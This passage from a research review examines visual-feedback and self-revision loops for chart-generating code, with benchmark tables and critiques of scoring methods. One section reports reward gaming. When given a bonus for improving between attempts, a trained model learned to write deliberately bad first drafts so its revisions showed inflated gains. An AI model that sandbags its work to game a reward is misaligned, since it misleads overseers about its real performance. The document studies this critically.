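| MatPlotAgent without the visual step | 66.7% | 65.8% | 66.3% |
| Full MatPlotAgent | 72.6% | 68.4% | 70.5% |

The visual step produced the whole gain on the hard tasks, while the other steps produced most of the gain on the easy ones. The percentages fit a set of 84 hard and 79 easy tasks, which would mean the visual step gained only five hard tasks and two easy ones.

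### Which defects the critic fixed

Yang and colleagues show four charts before and after visual feedback. The only defect they describe is jumbled text in one chart, which the feedback fixed. Anyone can see this sort of fault in the picture without knowing the data. They don't describe a case where the critic found a wrong column, a wrong sum or a missing filter, and they don't count the repairs by type.

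Other examples in the paper show that some visible faults also remained after the vision model's check. In one, the charts by GPT-4 and Magicoder both lacked some required elements, and in the hardest example no model drew a correct chart.

The critic may well have fixed some data errors, especially where the request contained the numbers. But the published results give no evidence that it did, and an average score can't show whether a chart gained ten points from tidier labels or correct bars.

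### PlotGen's separate critics

PlotGen, which Goswami and colleagues presented at a workshop in April 2025, uses separate critics for numbers, wording and appearance, while MatPlotAgent uses one critic to check for every kind of fault. PlotGen's critic for numbers has the original data, so it could catch errors that MatPlotAgent's critic cannot detect, such as takings plotted in place of budgets.

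Goswami and colleagues removed the critics one at a time to see what each contributed. Scores fell by 5 to 7 percent without the critic for wording, and by 10 to 15 percent without the critic for appearance. They give no figure for the critic that checks numbers, which is the one most relevant to silent errors, so the test does not show whether it helped.

The critic for appearance probably had the larger effect because charts score higher on MatPlotBench when they look like the reference. It might not have the larger effect on a benchmark that checked the plotted values.

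They also give inconsistent figures for PlotGen's overall advantage, 4 to 6 percent in one place and 10 to 12 percent in another. Both figures compare whole systems that differ in more than their critics.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a related result in *METAL*. Their chart-generation system corrected its own charts better when it criticised the picture and the code separately. This supports dividing up the work, but it is not evidence that a critic assigned to check numbers finds wrong ones.

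### An optional visual tool

*DatawiseAgent* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller comparison. Its system, also called DatawiseAgent, does general data science work in a notebook, a document that mixes text with runnable code. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to build a visual tool that looks at a chart and judges whether it meets a written description. An agent could call the tool up to five times per task. They added it to DatawiseAgent and to AutoGen, an existing framework in which several agents work together by conversing, and ran both on MatPlotBench. GPT-4o judged the results because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4V.

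Each cell gives the result without the tool and then with it.

| System and model | Charts completed (of 100) | Charts scoring 80 or more | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatawiseAgent, GPT-4o mini | 99 → 99 | 34 → 39 | 55.85 → 58.60 |
| DatawiseAgent, GPT-4o | 100 → 99 | 43 → 44 | 61.22 → 64.33 |
| DatawiseAgent, Qwen2.5-72B | 98 → 99 | 37 → 42 | 56.61 → 61.88 |
| AutoGen, GPT-4o mini | 92 → 90 | 32 → 32 | 51.82 → 52.07 |
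| AutoGen, GPT-4o | 97 → 99 | 39 → 36 | 60.42 → 63.60 |
| AutoGen, Qwen2.5-72B | 65 → 85 | 26 → 32 | 40.80 → 53.72 |

The average score rose in all six comparisons, but usually by less than in the 2024 test. DatawiseAgent's gains of about 3 to 5 points are the clearest evidence that the tool improved the charts themselves, because the number of completed charts hardly changed. DatawiseAgent with GPT-4o averaged 6.41 calls to its language model per task without the tool and 7.56 with it, so the agent did not use the tool for long rounds of revision.

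AutoGen's gain of 13 points with Qwen is the largest in the table, but it came almost entirely from completing more charts. If missing charts scored zero, the completed ones averaged about 62.8 points without the tool and 63.2 with it. Visual feedback can't repair a script that produces no image, but the agent may have done more to produce one because it needed an image to call the tool.

The same calculation reverses MatPlotAgent's lead over a single attempt. When You and colleagues ran both with GPT-4o, MatPlotAgent averaged 57.86 points and the single attempt 45.28. But MatPlotAgent completed 95 charts and the single attempt only 68, so the average per completed chart was about 61 for MatPlotAgent and 67 for the single attempt. The 27 extra charts were probably harder, which would pull MatPlotAgent's average down, so these figures don't show whether its charts were better or worse.

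### Resemblance and correct values

All the MatPlotBench scores measure how much a chart looks like its reference, which is a poor test of whether its values are right. In the film table, the average budget falls from 100 in year one to 60 in year two, while the average takings fall from 160 to 60. Suppose a script plots the average takings and labels the axis "Average budget". Plotting software usually fits the axis to the data, so the wrong chart and the correct one would both show a straight line from the upper left to the lower right. They would differ only in the numbers along the axis, and a judge scoring by resemblance might take off only a few points.

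Scoring a chart by its resemblance to a reference can also be too strict when the chart meets the request in another way. For this reason, Yang, who reproduced MatPlotAgent in 2026 and also tried a different critic, scored charts against both the reference and the request. The original method has still spread to other work, such as *VisCoder2* (2025), which uses almost the same scoring prompt with an added instruction to ignore differences in colour.

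Stronger judges do not remove the problem. In *ChartJudgeBench*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 26 models judge 315 charts, each drawn by a language model as a copy of a reference chart. Some of the judges had drawn some of these charts. Five experts had labelled about half of the charts as faithful copies. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the labels 75.6 percent of the time but accepted 42 percent of the flawed copies. GPT-5.2 agreed 74.3 percent of the time, accepting only 16 percent of the flawed copies but rejecting 35 percent of the faithful ones. One judge accepted a copy with incomplete data.

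These two judges did better when choosing between two charts, one of which had a single planted flaw. Gemini 3 Pro picked the better chart 95 percent of the time, and GPT-5.2 80 percent. But the 26 models averaged only 35 percent on this task, against 62 percent on judging copies. An answer counted only if the model picked the better chart in both orders, and many models tended to favour a fixed position. Researchers with a strong judge could still test a feedback loop by showing the judge the charts from before and after the revision, in both orders, and asking which is better. The judge would need the data to check the values.

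Results from Tang and colleagues show that a chart's appearance can be a poor guide to the accuracy of its data. They asked models to draw charts from company financial reports and scored each picture with their yes-or-no questions. When the models received only the relevant tables, Claude 4.5 Opus scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 Flash for its pictures (0.57 against 0.54), but its F1 score for the numbers it had calculated for those charts was much lower (0.18 against 0.48).

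The test needs to include the correct values. *AIDABench* (2026) gives its judge a list of facts that the chart must show, awards one point for each, and scores readability separately. The judge must mark a fact as missing if it can't see it in the chart. For the film request, the list might include an average budget of 100 in year one. The chart of takings would fail that item however closely it resembled the reference. Someone has to work out the correct values beforehand, and the judge still has to read them from an image.

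Scoring by resemblance also gives partial credit for misleading charts. Yang and colleagues' guide for human raters gives 30 to 49 points to a chart that differs from the reference in ways that change the data's overall message, and zero to a missing chart. VisEval gives zero to both. A system can therefore raise its MatPlotBench average by producing a misleading chart where it would otherwise have crashed, even though a user would notice the crash and might believe the chart.

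## Code that now runs or a chart that is now right

A system can raise its average score over all charts by repairing scripts that had crashed or by improving charts that already worked. Yang's rerun of MatPlotAgent shows how much the repairs can contribute. Yang compared the full system with two single-attempt methods, including one in which the model was told to reason in steps before writing code. Each score is the average of two ratings, one for how closely the chart resembles the reference chart and one for how well it follows the request.

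| Method | Charts completed (of 100) | Average score | Average over completed charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 95 | 66.67 | 69.71 |
| Single attempt, reasoning in steps | 93 | 67.65 | 72.49 |
| MatPlotAgent-style system | 100 | 71.56 | 71.56 |

Among completed charts, the system's lead over the plain single attempt shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.9, and the single attempt that reasons in steps scores slightly higher than the system. As in the tests by You and colleagues, the missing charts were probably harder, so leaving them out favors the single attempts. A fairer test compares the same charts before and after revision.

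### The same charts before and after

Tang, Zhang and colleagues at Brown University and Amazon made that comparison in *MM-ReCoder* (2026), using a slightly different task in which a model receives a picture of a chart and writes Matplotlib code to reproduce it. Software runs the code and returns either the rendered chart or the error message, and the model then revises its code.

The test used ChartMimic, a collection of charts like those in scientific papers. Its "low-level" score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the text, colours, chart type and layout match the original. The last two columns of this table cover only charts that rendered both before and after revision. They show how revision changed the score and how often the score rose or fell.

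| Model | Code that ran | Average score | Change on charts that rendered both times | Charts that rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8% → 85.5% | 65.1 → 66.6 | −1.03 | 6.0% / 14.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.2% → 95.5% | 80.9 → 81.3 | −0.26 | 13.4% / 13.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.5% → 93.2% | 72.3 → 75.9 | +0.22 | 15.9% / 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% → 96.7% | 81.8 → 82.9 | +0.85 | 22.4% / 12.0% |
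| MM-ReCoder | 92.5% → 96.5% | 83.5 → 84.8 | +0.30 | 7.3% / 4.5% |

Qwen3-VL-8B's average score rose by 1.5 points and the share of its code that ran rose by 10.7 percentage points, but its working charts got worse. An invented example with ten charts shows how this can happen. On the first attempt, eight charts render and score 85 each, and two scripts crash and score zero, so the average is 68. On the second attempt, the eight working charts drop to 84 each, one of the crashed scripts produces a chart that scores 60, and the other still crashes. The average rises to 73.2 because the new chart adds 6 points, while the lower scores on the other eight subtract only 0.8.

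The rescued charts also seem to have been poor. If a crash scores zero and no working script broke, Qwen3-VL-8B's rescued charts must have averaged only about 21 points, against 87 for the charts that rendered at first, to produce the published average. If they averaged more, revision must have broken some working scripts, which the figure of −1.03 leaves out. Either way, the rise in running code overstates the improvement. In tests of nvAgent on VisEval, about 30 percent of the scripts that stopped crashing also drew a wrong chart.

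Tang, Zhang and colleagues' results are mixed, although they present the decline on working charts as a general weakness of existing models. GPT-4o improved almost twice as many charts as it damaged, and up to 0.8 points of its 1.1-point gain came from charts that had already rendered. The low-level score leaves out the plotted values, so a rise in it is weak evidence that the data became more accurate.

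The same split appears with animations. *ManimCode* (Liang and Liao, 2026) had a small untrained model write, review and revise programs that draw educational videos. The loop raised the share of programs that rendered from 7.0 to 52.6 percent on one test set, but the average quality of the rendered videos rose only from 2.34 to 2.48 out of 5. On another test set, the share rose from 31 to 82 percent and quality stayed at 3.0. The newly rendered videos may have been harder to make, which would lower the average and hide some improvement in the others.

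### Training a model to correct itself

In MM-ReCoder, Tang, Zhang and colleagues tried to teach Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to improve its own charts. They first trained it on 160,000 pairs of charts and code, which raised its first-attempt score from 56.2 to 79.1, but the model then repeated its first answer in more than 80 percent of second attempts. They next trained it on 7,000 examples of successful revision by Qwen3-VL-235B. The model started making changes again, but on charts that had already rendered, the changes lowered the score by 0.54 points on average.

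They then turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. The method they used compares eight attempts at a time. Each attempt gets a reward R, and its advantage is

A = (R − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards.

Training favours attempts with a positive advantage and discourages the others. Most of the reward came from the low-level score, and a smaller part came from a larger model's rating of how closely the chart resembled the original.

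In the first stage, the model writes one draft and eight alternative revisions of it. Any difference in reward must therefore come from the revision, so the model learns which changes help. If each revision had its own draft, a weak revision of a good draft could earn a higher reward than a strong revision of a bad one. In the second stage, the model writes eight separate drafts and revises each one, and training uses the reward for the final chart to improve both the drafts and the revisions.

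Trials without the first stage show why it mattered. When the team trained on both attempts from the start, the model repeated its first answer 47 percent of the time and improved only 3.4 percent of charts. They explain that its revisions of working charts tended to do harm, so repeating itself was safer. When they added a bonus for improving between attempts, the model learned to write bad first drafts. Only 64.5 percent of its first scripts ran, and the score rose from 66.7 on the first draft to 84.3 on the second. On charts that rendered both times, the average gain was 10.11 points, by far the largest in the trials, yet the final charts were hardly better than without the bonus (84.3 against 83.9). A gain between drafts therefore means little without a check on the first draft's quality.

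The finished model improved charts that had already rendered, raising their scores by 0.30 points out of 100. That accounts for at most 0.3 of the 1.3 points it gained between its first and second attempts, and the rest came from scripts that failed at first and then ran. The third attempt added 0.12 points and the fourth added 0.10, but the fifth lowered the score by 0.12. Among the charts whose scores rose after one revision, the researchers could easily see an improvement in 76.5 percent.

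A version of MM-ReCoder trained only for single attempts scored 84.3, against 84.8 for MM-ReCoder after two attempts and 86.5 after four. Most of the benefit of training therefore came from writing better code on the first attempt, and the ability to revise added half a point with one revision.

MM-ReCoder improved most at not making charts worse. Qwen3-VL-235B made 73 charts worse when it revised them. In 15 of these, it had misidentified the differences between the charts, in 33 it had identified them correctly but its code did not fix them, and in 25 it fixed them but broke something else. MM-ReCoder made only 26 charts worse, including only 5 in which a successful fix broke something else.

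### A retry loop that responds to errors

VegaChat's retry loop sends a chart back to the model only when its notation is invalid or the chart is empty. Hostnik and Sokolov compared VegaChat with systems that had no such loop. This table gives each system's share of failed charts on ChartLLM, the harder of their two sets of requests.

| System | Produced an error | Produced an error or an empty chart |
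|---|---|---|
| VegaChat | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| CoML4VIS | 7.9% | 14.3% |
| LIDA, drawing with Matplotlib | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| LIDA, drawing with Altair | 9.5% | 21.4% |

The loop removed every error, but some charts were still empty. These made up 0.8 percent of charts on ChartLLM, or one in 126, and about two in 755 on the easier set. Hostnik and Sokolov therefore argue for counting empty charts as well as errors.

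The paper's evidence that the charts became more accurate is much weaker. On its image-based score, VegaChat averaged 56.7 percent on ChartLLM and CoML4VIS averaged 52.8 percent, with overlapping margins of error. On the resemblance score from MatPlotBench, CoML4VIS led by 30.5 to 26.2. VegaChat had far fewer empty charts but no clear lead in resemblance. If empty charts score close to zero, CoML4VIS's charts that did show data were on average at least as close to the references as VegaChat's. But the two systems use different plotting software and prompts, so this comparison can't show how the loop affected the charts it repaired.

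### Better answers and better charts in Text2Vis

Each task in the Text2Vis benchmark requires a chart and a short written answer, such as a line chart of unemployment and the year it was highest. After one round of comments on both the answer and the code, GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 26 to 42 percent. A result passes if the code runs, the answer is correct, and the chart scores at least 3.5 out of 5 for both readability and correctness, so a passing chart can still be somewhat inaccurate.

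*Text2Vis* reports each criterion separately, which shows what changed. All rows are for GPT-4o.

| Feedback before one revision | Code ran | Answer correct | Chart correctness (of 5) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, first attempt only | 87% | 42% | 3.15 | 26% |
| Error messages | 94% | 37% | 4.02 | 34% |
| Comments on the answer | 86% | 47% | 3.20 | 28% |
| Comments on the answer and code | 94% | 53% | 4.02 | 42% |
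| Comments on the answer, code and picture | 93% | 46% | 4.23 | 41% |

Better answers and better charts contributed about equally to the rise in the pass rate from 26 to 42 percent. The share of results with a correct answer rose from 42 to 53 percent, a factor of 1.26. Among those results, the share that also passed on the other criteria rose from 62 percent (26 of 42) to 79 percent (42 of 53), a factor of 1.28. Multiplying the two factors gives the whole increase in the pass rate.

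Error messages alone produced half the gain. Charts revised after error messages alone had the same average correctness score as charts revised after comments on the answer and code. With the comments, however, 53 percent of answers were correct, compared with 37 percent with error messages alone, which matters to someone who wants the answer in words.

Unlike the Qwen3 models on ChartMimic, GPT-4o must also have improved charts that had already rendered. On the first attempt, 13 percent of scripts failed to run. Even if revision had fixed all of them and each had scored a perfect 5, the average correctness score would have risen by only 0.65, but it rose by 0.87. Some of the improvement may come simply from having a second attempt, since error messages can't help improve a chart whose script already runs.

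The judge had the data table and could in principle notice a wrong value. The tables averaged ten rows, so there was little data for a model to mishandle. But GPT-4o was both critic and judge. With Gemini 1.5 as the critic instead, the pass rate after comments on the answer and code was 36 percent. People checked a sample of the first attempts, but not the revised charts, and largely agreed with GPT-4o's scores.

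The paper's text describes the share of correct answers as stable when the critic also commented on the picture, but its table shows a fall from 53 to 46 percent. The published prompt for revising results mentions a ground-truth answer among the material supplied, but the list of inputs below it does not include one. If the critic did see the correct answers, the rise from 42 to 53 percent would overstate the improvement a user could expect.

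### Having a picture to match

MM-ReCoder could always compare its chart with the original. In one example, its first attempt plotted points at the wrong heights, and its second corrected them. The model could see this mistake because the original chart showed the correct heights.

A target picture also lets a system reject bad revisions. *Improved Iterative Refinement for Chart-to-Code Generation via Structured Instruction* (2025) describes a loop that keeps a new version only if a combination of several image-similarity measures puts it closer to the original. *VisRefiner* (2026) reports the effect of such a filter on a related task, writing code to reproduce a screenshot of a web page. Over five revisions, an untrained model's score fell from 87.5 to 86.6, but it rose to 87.9 when the researchers kept the best version so far, chosen by its similarity to the screenshot. For a model trained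 to revise, the fifth revision scored 92.6 and the best version so far scored 94.2.

A user who asks how film budgets have changed supplies no picture of the correct chart. If one version shows the total budget rising and the next shows the mean falling, comparing the images can't show which is closer to the right answer. The system has to rely on a critic's opinion, as ManimCode does when it keeps the version that its own reviewer scored highest. In one example from Liang and Liao, a revision moved a list away from a progress bar but pushed it off the bottom of the frame, and the next revision put it back over the bar. The reviewer scored the second revision lower, so the loop kept the first, with the list still cut off.

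MM-ReCoder and similar systems therefore probably gain more on working charts than the same amount of revision would gain on a data question. Visible faults such as overlapping labels are the exception.

### Revision against a fresh attempt

Revision also takes extra model calls, which could instead be used to generate a new script from scratch. If the system does this only when the first script crashes, it never damages a working chart.

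Qwen3-VL-8B's first-attempt code failed to run for 25.2 percent of charts, and revision raised the share that ran by 10.7 points. Starting over on only the failed charts would match that gain if the new code ran 42 percent of the time (10.7 / 25.2). The first attempt ran for 75 percent of all charts, but the ones it failed on were probably harder, so only a test could show whether a fresh attempt would reach 42 percent on them.

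In *METAL*, Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind on charts, also using ChartMimic. They compared five rounds of revision with the best of five independent attempts. Software picked the best attempt using a preset score that averages how well the text, chart type, colours and layout match the original.

| Model | Single attempt | Best of five attempts | Five rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
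| GPT-4o | 81.26% | 82.32% | 86.46% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 40.45% | 43.13% | 51.78% |

Revision scored clearly higher than the best of five attempts with both models. For GPT-4o, most of the difference came from the text in the charts, which scored 86.31 percent with revision and 75.47 percent for the best of five. Layout was slightly worse with revision.

However, Li and colleagues matched the number of rounds, not the amount of computation. Each round of revision can take three model calls: one to critique the picture, one to critique the code, and one to write the new version. Five rounds could therefore take 16 calls, including the first attempt, against 5 for the independent attempts. Li and colleagues also found that the system's score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) it read and wrote, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the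 number of tokens.

Revision did not always help GPT-4o. With a single critic for both the picture and the code, it scored 80.86 percent, slightly below a single attempt. With only the critic that reads the code, it scored 82.96 percent, barely above the best of five fresh attempts. With only the critic that looks at the picture, it scored 84.31 percent. Seeing the chart therefore seems to have helped more than rereading the code, at least when there was an original chart to compare it with.

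Neither Text2Vis nor Yang's rerun of MatPlotAgent compared revision with fresh attempts, so it remains unclear which works better for requests about data. In Text2Vis, giving GPT-4o three solved examples similar to the request raised its pass rate on a single attempt from 26 to 31 percent, without any revision.

Studies of other tasks have come closer to comparing revision with fresh attempts that use the same number of tokens. *IntroSVG* (2026) tested a model trained to revise its own vector drawings. Three revisions used about 8,800 tokens, and choosing the best of four fresh drawings used about 8,500. First drafts scored 29.76 on a standard measure of how far a set of pictures differs from real ones, where lower is better. Choosing the best of four lowered the score to 28.43, and revision lowered it to 26.18. For ordinary programming problems, *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) compared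 up to five rounds of repair using error messages with five independent attempts. Repair did as well or better for all but the smallest of the four models, which has 8 billion parameters, and used 11 to 54 percent fewer tokens for all four.

Earlier evidence was less favourable. Liang and Liao cite a 2024 study by Olausson and colleagues for the finding that repairing code is often little better than generating new attempts with the same amount of computation. Models have improved since then, which may explain the difference. However, these programming tests measure whether code works, and a plotting script can work and still draw the wrong chart.

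More rounds of revision may also help little. *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* gave GPT-6 Astra four times the usual budget for refining its drawings. The share of structural requirements it met rose from 85.6 to 86.8 percent, and when whole drawings were compared, the longer runs won 50.5 percent of the time, about what chance would give.

For a data question, fresh attempts can also reveal that a request leaves the calculation open, which revising one script would hide. If three of five scripts for the film request draw a rising line and two draw a falling one, the system can detect the ambiguity and ask the user which calculation they want. Agreement among scripts is weaker evidence, since they can share a mistake, as GPT-4o's 100 trimmed histograms did in the experiment by Ni and colleagues.

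## When criticism of a rendered chart helps and when it does harm

Yang, at the University of Texas at Dallas, reran MatPlotAgent to prepare for a narrower experiment, reported in November 2026. The experiment tested whether a critic gives better advice if it has to describe the chart before suggesting changes.

The rebuilt loop, with GPT-5.4-mini doing every job, averaged 71.56 points on MatPlotBench against 66.67 for a single attempt, partly because it completed five more charts. The scoring software replaces a missing chart with an empty image, which can earn a few points. When missing charts scored zero, the single attempt's average fell to 66.23.

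Yang compared critics using only the rubric score, which measures how well a chart meets the request, and left out the chart's resemblance to the reference.

### Describing the chart before repairing it

The original critic, from the MatPlotAgent system by Yang and colleagues, gives free-form advice, and its prompt invites cosmetic suggestions as well as real repairs.

Yang's new critic gets the same material (the request, the code and the rendered chart) but must reply in two parts. The first part describes what the chart shows, where that differs from the request, and which code probably caused the difference. The second lists changes to the code and the parts to keep. The idea came from *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026), which found that the hidden steps some models use to "imagine" images added little to their answers, and had a model describe the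 imagined changes in words instead.

Suppose a user asks for the average film budget per year and the script plots the total. The original critic might list a larger title, lighter gridlines and a different calculation, all with equal weight. The new critic should write that the line shows total budgets, that the user asked for averages, and that the script sums the budgets instead of averaging them. It should then tell the code-writing model to replace the sum with a mean and keep the line chart as it is. If the repair goes wrong, a person can read the critic's reply and see whether it misread the picture or asked for too large a change.

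The new prompt adds a request for a description and an instruction that the critic preserve what is correct, and it drops the old prompt's request for better aesthetics. Yang's comparison tests these changes together, so it can't show how much the description contributed. Neither prompt gives the critic a way to declare the chart finished.

Extra computation does not explain the results. On 30 test cases, the new prompt was slightly longer, but the replies were shorter, and each call to the critic cost 13 to 46 percent less, depending on the model.

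### One firm gain and two uncertain ones

Yang ran both versions with three models. In each run, the same model wrote the code, fixed errors and criticised the chart. This table gives the average rubric scores assigned by GPT-5.4.

| Model | Original critic | New critic | Gain | 95% interval for the gain | Charts better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.02 | 78.43 | +8.41 | 5.28 to 11.58 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
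| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.93 | 80.11 | +1.18 | −1.57 to 3.73 | 49 / 5 / 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.87 | 77.49 | +0.62 | −1.24 to 2.75 | 49 / 4 / 47 |

The intervals come from a paired bootstrap. For each of the 100 tasks, Yang subtracted the original critic's score from the new critic's score, which cancels out the difficulty of the task. Yang then drew 100 of these differences at random, allowing repeats, averaged them, and repeated the process 20,000 times. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the averages. If it includes zero, as it does for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, a similar set of tasks could easily have shown no gain or a small loss.

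The width of an interval also indicates how much the change in score varied from chart to chart. For GPT-5.4-mini, the changes must have had a standard deviation of about 13 points, so an average gain of 1.18 is small compared with that variation. Distinguishing a gain of that size from zero would take roughly 500 tasks.

The Gemini result held up in further checks. Yang had used 30 of the 100 tasks to develop the new prompt, so the gain might have come from tuning it to those tasks. On the other 70, Gemini 3 Flash gained 8.81 points. With GPT-4o as the judge, it gained 7.70 points on all 100 tasks. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged charts from 30 of the 70 tasks, the new critic led by 8.42 points.

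That last judge's scores rose by 2.99 points for GPT-5.4-mini, with an interval of 0.68 to 5.42, and fell by 0.91 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where 9 charts improved and 21 got worse. The GPT-5.4-mini gain may be real, but it is based on only 30 charts and one judge.

All of these scores come from models, not people. Yang also ran each task only once per critic. This matters less for the averages, because the interval already reflects random variation between runs. But for an individual chart that scored lower under the new critic, we can't tell whether bad advice spoiled it or it came out worse by chance.

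The study also did not test the loop without the visual step, so it is unclear how much Gemini 3 Flash gained from looking at its chart. The 8.41-point difference shows only that one set of instructions worked better than another for that model.

### Weak charts gained most

Yang grouped the tasks by how closely the original loop's chart resembled the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. This table shows the change in rubric score when the new critic replaced the original one, with the number of charts in brackets.

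| Resemblance score | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | +12.45 (20) | +11.05 (4) | +8.88 (5) |
| 20 to 40 | +16.65 (26) | +8.52 (17) | +3.12 (24) |
| 40 to 60 | +3.90 (13) | −3.17 (20) | −1.23 (16) |
| 60 or more | +2.66 (41) | −0.13 (59) | −0.68 (55) |

The 46 weakest Gemini charts account for about 81 percent of that model's total gain. The other two models gained on their weak charts and lost a little on the rest.

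Gemini 3 Flash gained much more than GPT-5.4-mini partly because it had more weak charts to repair. If GPT-5.4-mini had made the same gains in each band but had Gemini's mix of charts, its average gain would have been about 4 points instead of 1.2. The difference in mix still leaves about half of Gemini's 8.41-point gain unexplained.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the two critics were equally good. A chart can land in the lowest band partly through bad luck, and a second run will usually score higher whatever the critic says. Some charts in the top band were lucky, and their scores tend to fall. Grouping the charts by their score before any criticism would have avoided most of this problem. The pattern is therefore suggestive for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and more convincing for Gemini 3 Flash, which gained in every band, including the top one, where chance should have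 lowered scores.

### Repaired charts and spoiled charts

Yang examined 30 of GPT-5.4-mini's tasks by hand to see what the new critic was doing. The score for each case is the average of its rubric score and its score for resemblance to the reference.

In one, the user asked for a stacked bar chart, and the original loop produced one whose bars did not match the values in the table. The new critic pointed out the mismatch, the model corrected the data, and the revised chart scored 39.35 points higher than the original loop's. The critic does not receive the data file, so the correct values must have appeared in the request, the code or the picture.

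A similar repair raised the score of a radial chart, which arranges its data in rings, by 48.60 points. The original chart had the wrong categories in the wrong order, and the new critic's description helped the model assign the data to the right rings. Both charts looked like the right type, so advice to improve their appearance would not have fixed these faults.

The new critic also made nearly correct charts worse. In one task, the original loop had already produced histograms close to what the user wanted. The new critic still listed minor concerns, the model rewrote working code, and the score was 26.60 points lower. Yang notes that the layout code in such scripts may sit beside the code that generates the data, so changing the spacing can alter the distribution that the chart shows.

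The worst case was a sunburst chart, which shows categories and their subdivisions as rings of segments. The critic raised a small styling issue, the attempted repair failed, and the score was 76.15 points lower than the original loop's. One such failure lowers the average score of 100 charts by about three quarters of a point. Keeping the earlier version whenever a repair fails might have prevented this loss.

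Of the 30 cases, 17 got worse. Yang attributed 13 of these mainly to excessive or faulty repair and three to misperception, in which the critic accepted a plausible chart with the wrong structure. In the remaining case, the request was ambiguous and the repair made things worse. Ten of the 17 were easy tasks that already had good charts, and repair was the problem in all ten. Among the other seven, repair and misperception caused three each.

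A critic that sees better would therefore not have saved most of these charts. But Yang picked the 30 cases by their scores to illustrate what can go wrong, so 13 out of 17 isn't an estimate of the share for the whole benchmark. Yang also doesn't report that a second person classified the cases.

### Letting the critic leave a chart alone

If needless repairs cause most of the damage, the obvious remedy is to let the critic leave a chart unchanged. Yang tested a gate that allows this on the same 30 cases with GPT-5.4-mini. This table compares the new critic with and without the gate. The third row is calculated from the published averages.

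| Cases | New critic | New critic with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 easy tasks that criticism had made worse | 76.34 | 79.08 |
| 10 hard tasks that criticism had improved | 74.80 | 63.38 |
| The other 10 | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| All 30 | 63.72 | 62.19 |

The gate protected good charts, saving 2.74 points per chart, but hard tasks lost 11.42 points each. It takes about four protected charts to offset the loss on one hard task.

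Results on the hard tasks suffered because the charts looked plausible. In two of the ten, the gate blocked a repair that the chart needed, and in three more it allowed only a small change when the chart's structure was wrong. One other failure came from the repair code and another from the plotting software. The critic has to detect a fault before it can call for a revision, and it can easily miss wrong values in a chart that has the right form.

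Yang's choice of cases biases the result. Yang included the ten hard tasks because the new critic had done well on them, and a second run seldom fully repeats such a success. This makes the gate look worse on the hard tasks than it probably is, and the same effect makes it look better on the easy ones. Strong charts are also more common in the full benchmark than among these 30, so a gate might help overall there.

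Yang also added an instruction to keep edits small, which lowered the overall average further, to 60.69. A study of ordinary programming seems to have found the opposite. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short programs, so they knew the smallest possible fix, and measured how much each model changed beyond it. For one bug that needed a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, though that rewrite and the one-line fix passed the same tests. When they told models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the excess editing fell by about a third and the share of working repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points.

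The difference probably comes from how large a repair each task needed. Each planted bug affected at most two lines, so a model that changed little was usually right. A stacked bar chart with the wrong values may need new code to read and arrange the data, and a model told to change little may only tidy the labels.

### Whether an edit leaves the data alone

A revision can fix the problem the critic raised but also change a number elsewhere in the chart without anyone noticing. Two benchmarks from 2026 try to account for this, and they differ in what their judges can see.

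*VisEditBench* (Rahman, Azimlu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,395 editing tasks. Each supplies a chart's code, a picture and an instruction, such as to stop the labels overlapping. Some charts came from questions people had posted online, and others were faulty charts that models had drawn. A judge model rates the edited chart on task accuracy, readability, visual quality and similarity to the target. An edit passes only if it does well on all four.

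The task-accuracy score runs from 0 to 5, and an edit gets a 5 only if it fixes the problem, preserves the meaning of the data and introduces no new faults. A lower score could therefore mean that a label still overlaps or that a bar has changed height, and the published results don't separate the two. The judge works from pictures and the instruction, so it would probably miss a small change in a value.

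The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 74.46 percent of the tasks. GPT-4o passed 55.75 percent, although 93 percent of its scripts ran. Rahman and colleagues built a system around GPT-4o that writes several versions of an edit, renders them, picks the best and refines it with feedback on the picture. The system raised the pass rate to 67.99 percent, compared with 59.86 percent without the refinement, so feedback after rendering appears to have helped beyond what choosing among several versions achieved.

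People who rated all of GPT-4o's edits from both versions also found an improvement, with the pass rate rising from 51.70 to 59.10 percent. That gain of 7.4 points is smaller than the 12.2 points measured with the judge model. Studies of visual feedback that rely only on automatic scores, as Yang's does, may overstate their gains in the same way.

Tang, DeLuca and colleagues (2026), in *ChartRevise*, measure unrequested changes directly. They split each instruction into separate requirements and list the other parts of the chart that have to change as a result. For example, if a user asks for blue bars to be made orange, a legend with its own colour setting has to change too. They count an edit as "exact" only if the code runs, every requirement is met, every dependent update is made and nothing else changes.

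The judge model reads the code before and after an edit but is not shown the rendered chart, so it can detect small changes to the data that a critic looking at the chart would probably miss. In one task, the user asked for a single value in a data series to go from 0.256 to 0.260. The model made that change but also raised a different value from 0.25 to 0.256. Because the judge works only from the code, it misses some overlapping labels, but it agreed with human verdicts on 93 percent of a sample of edits.

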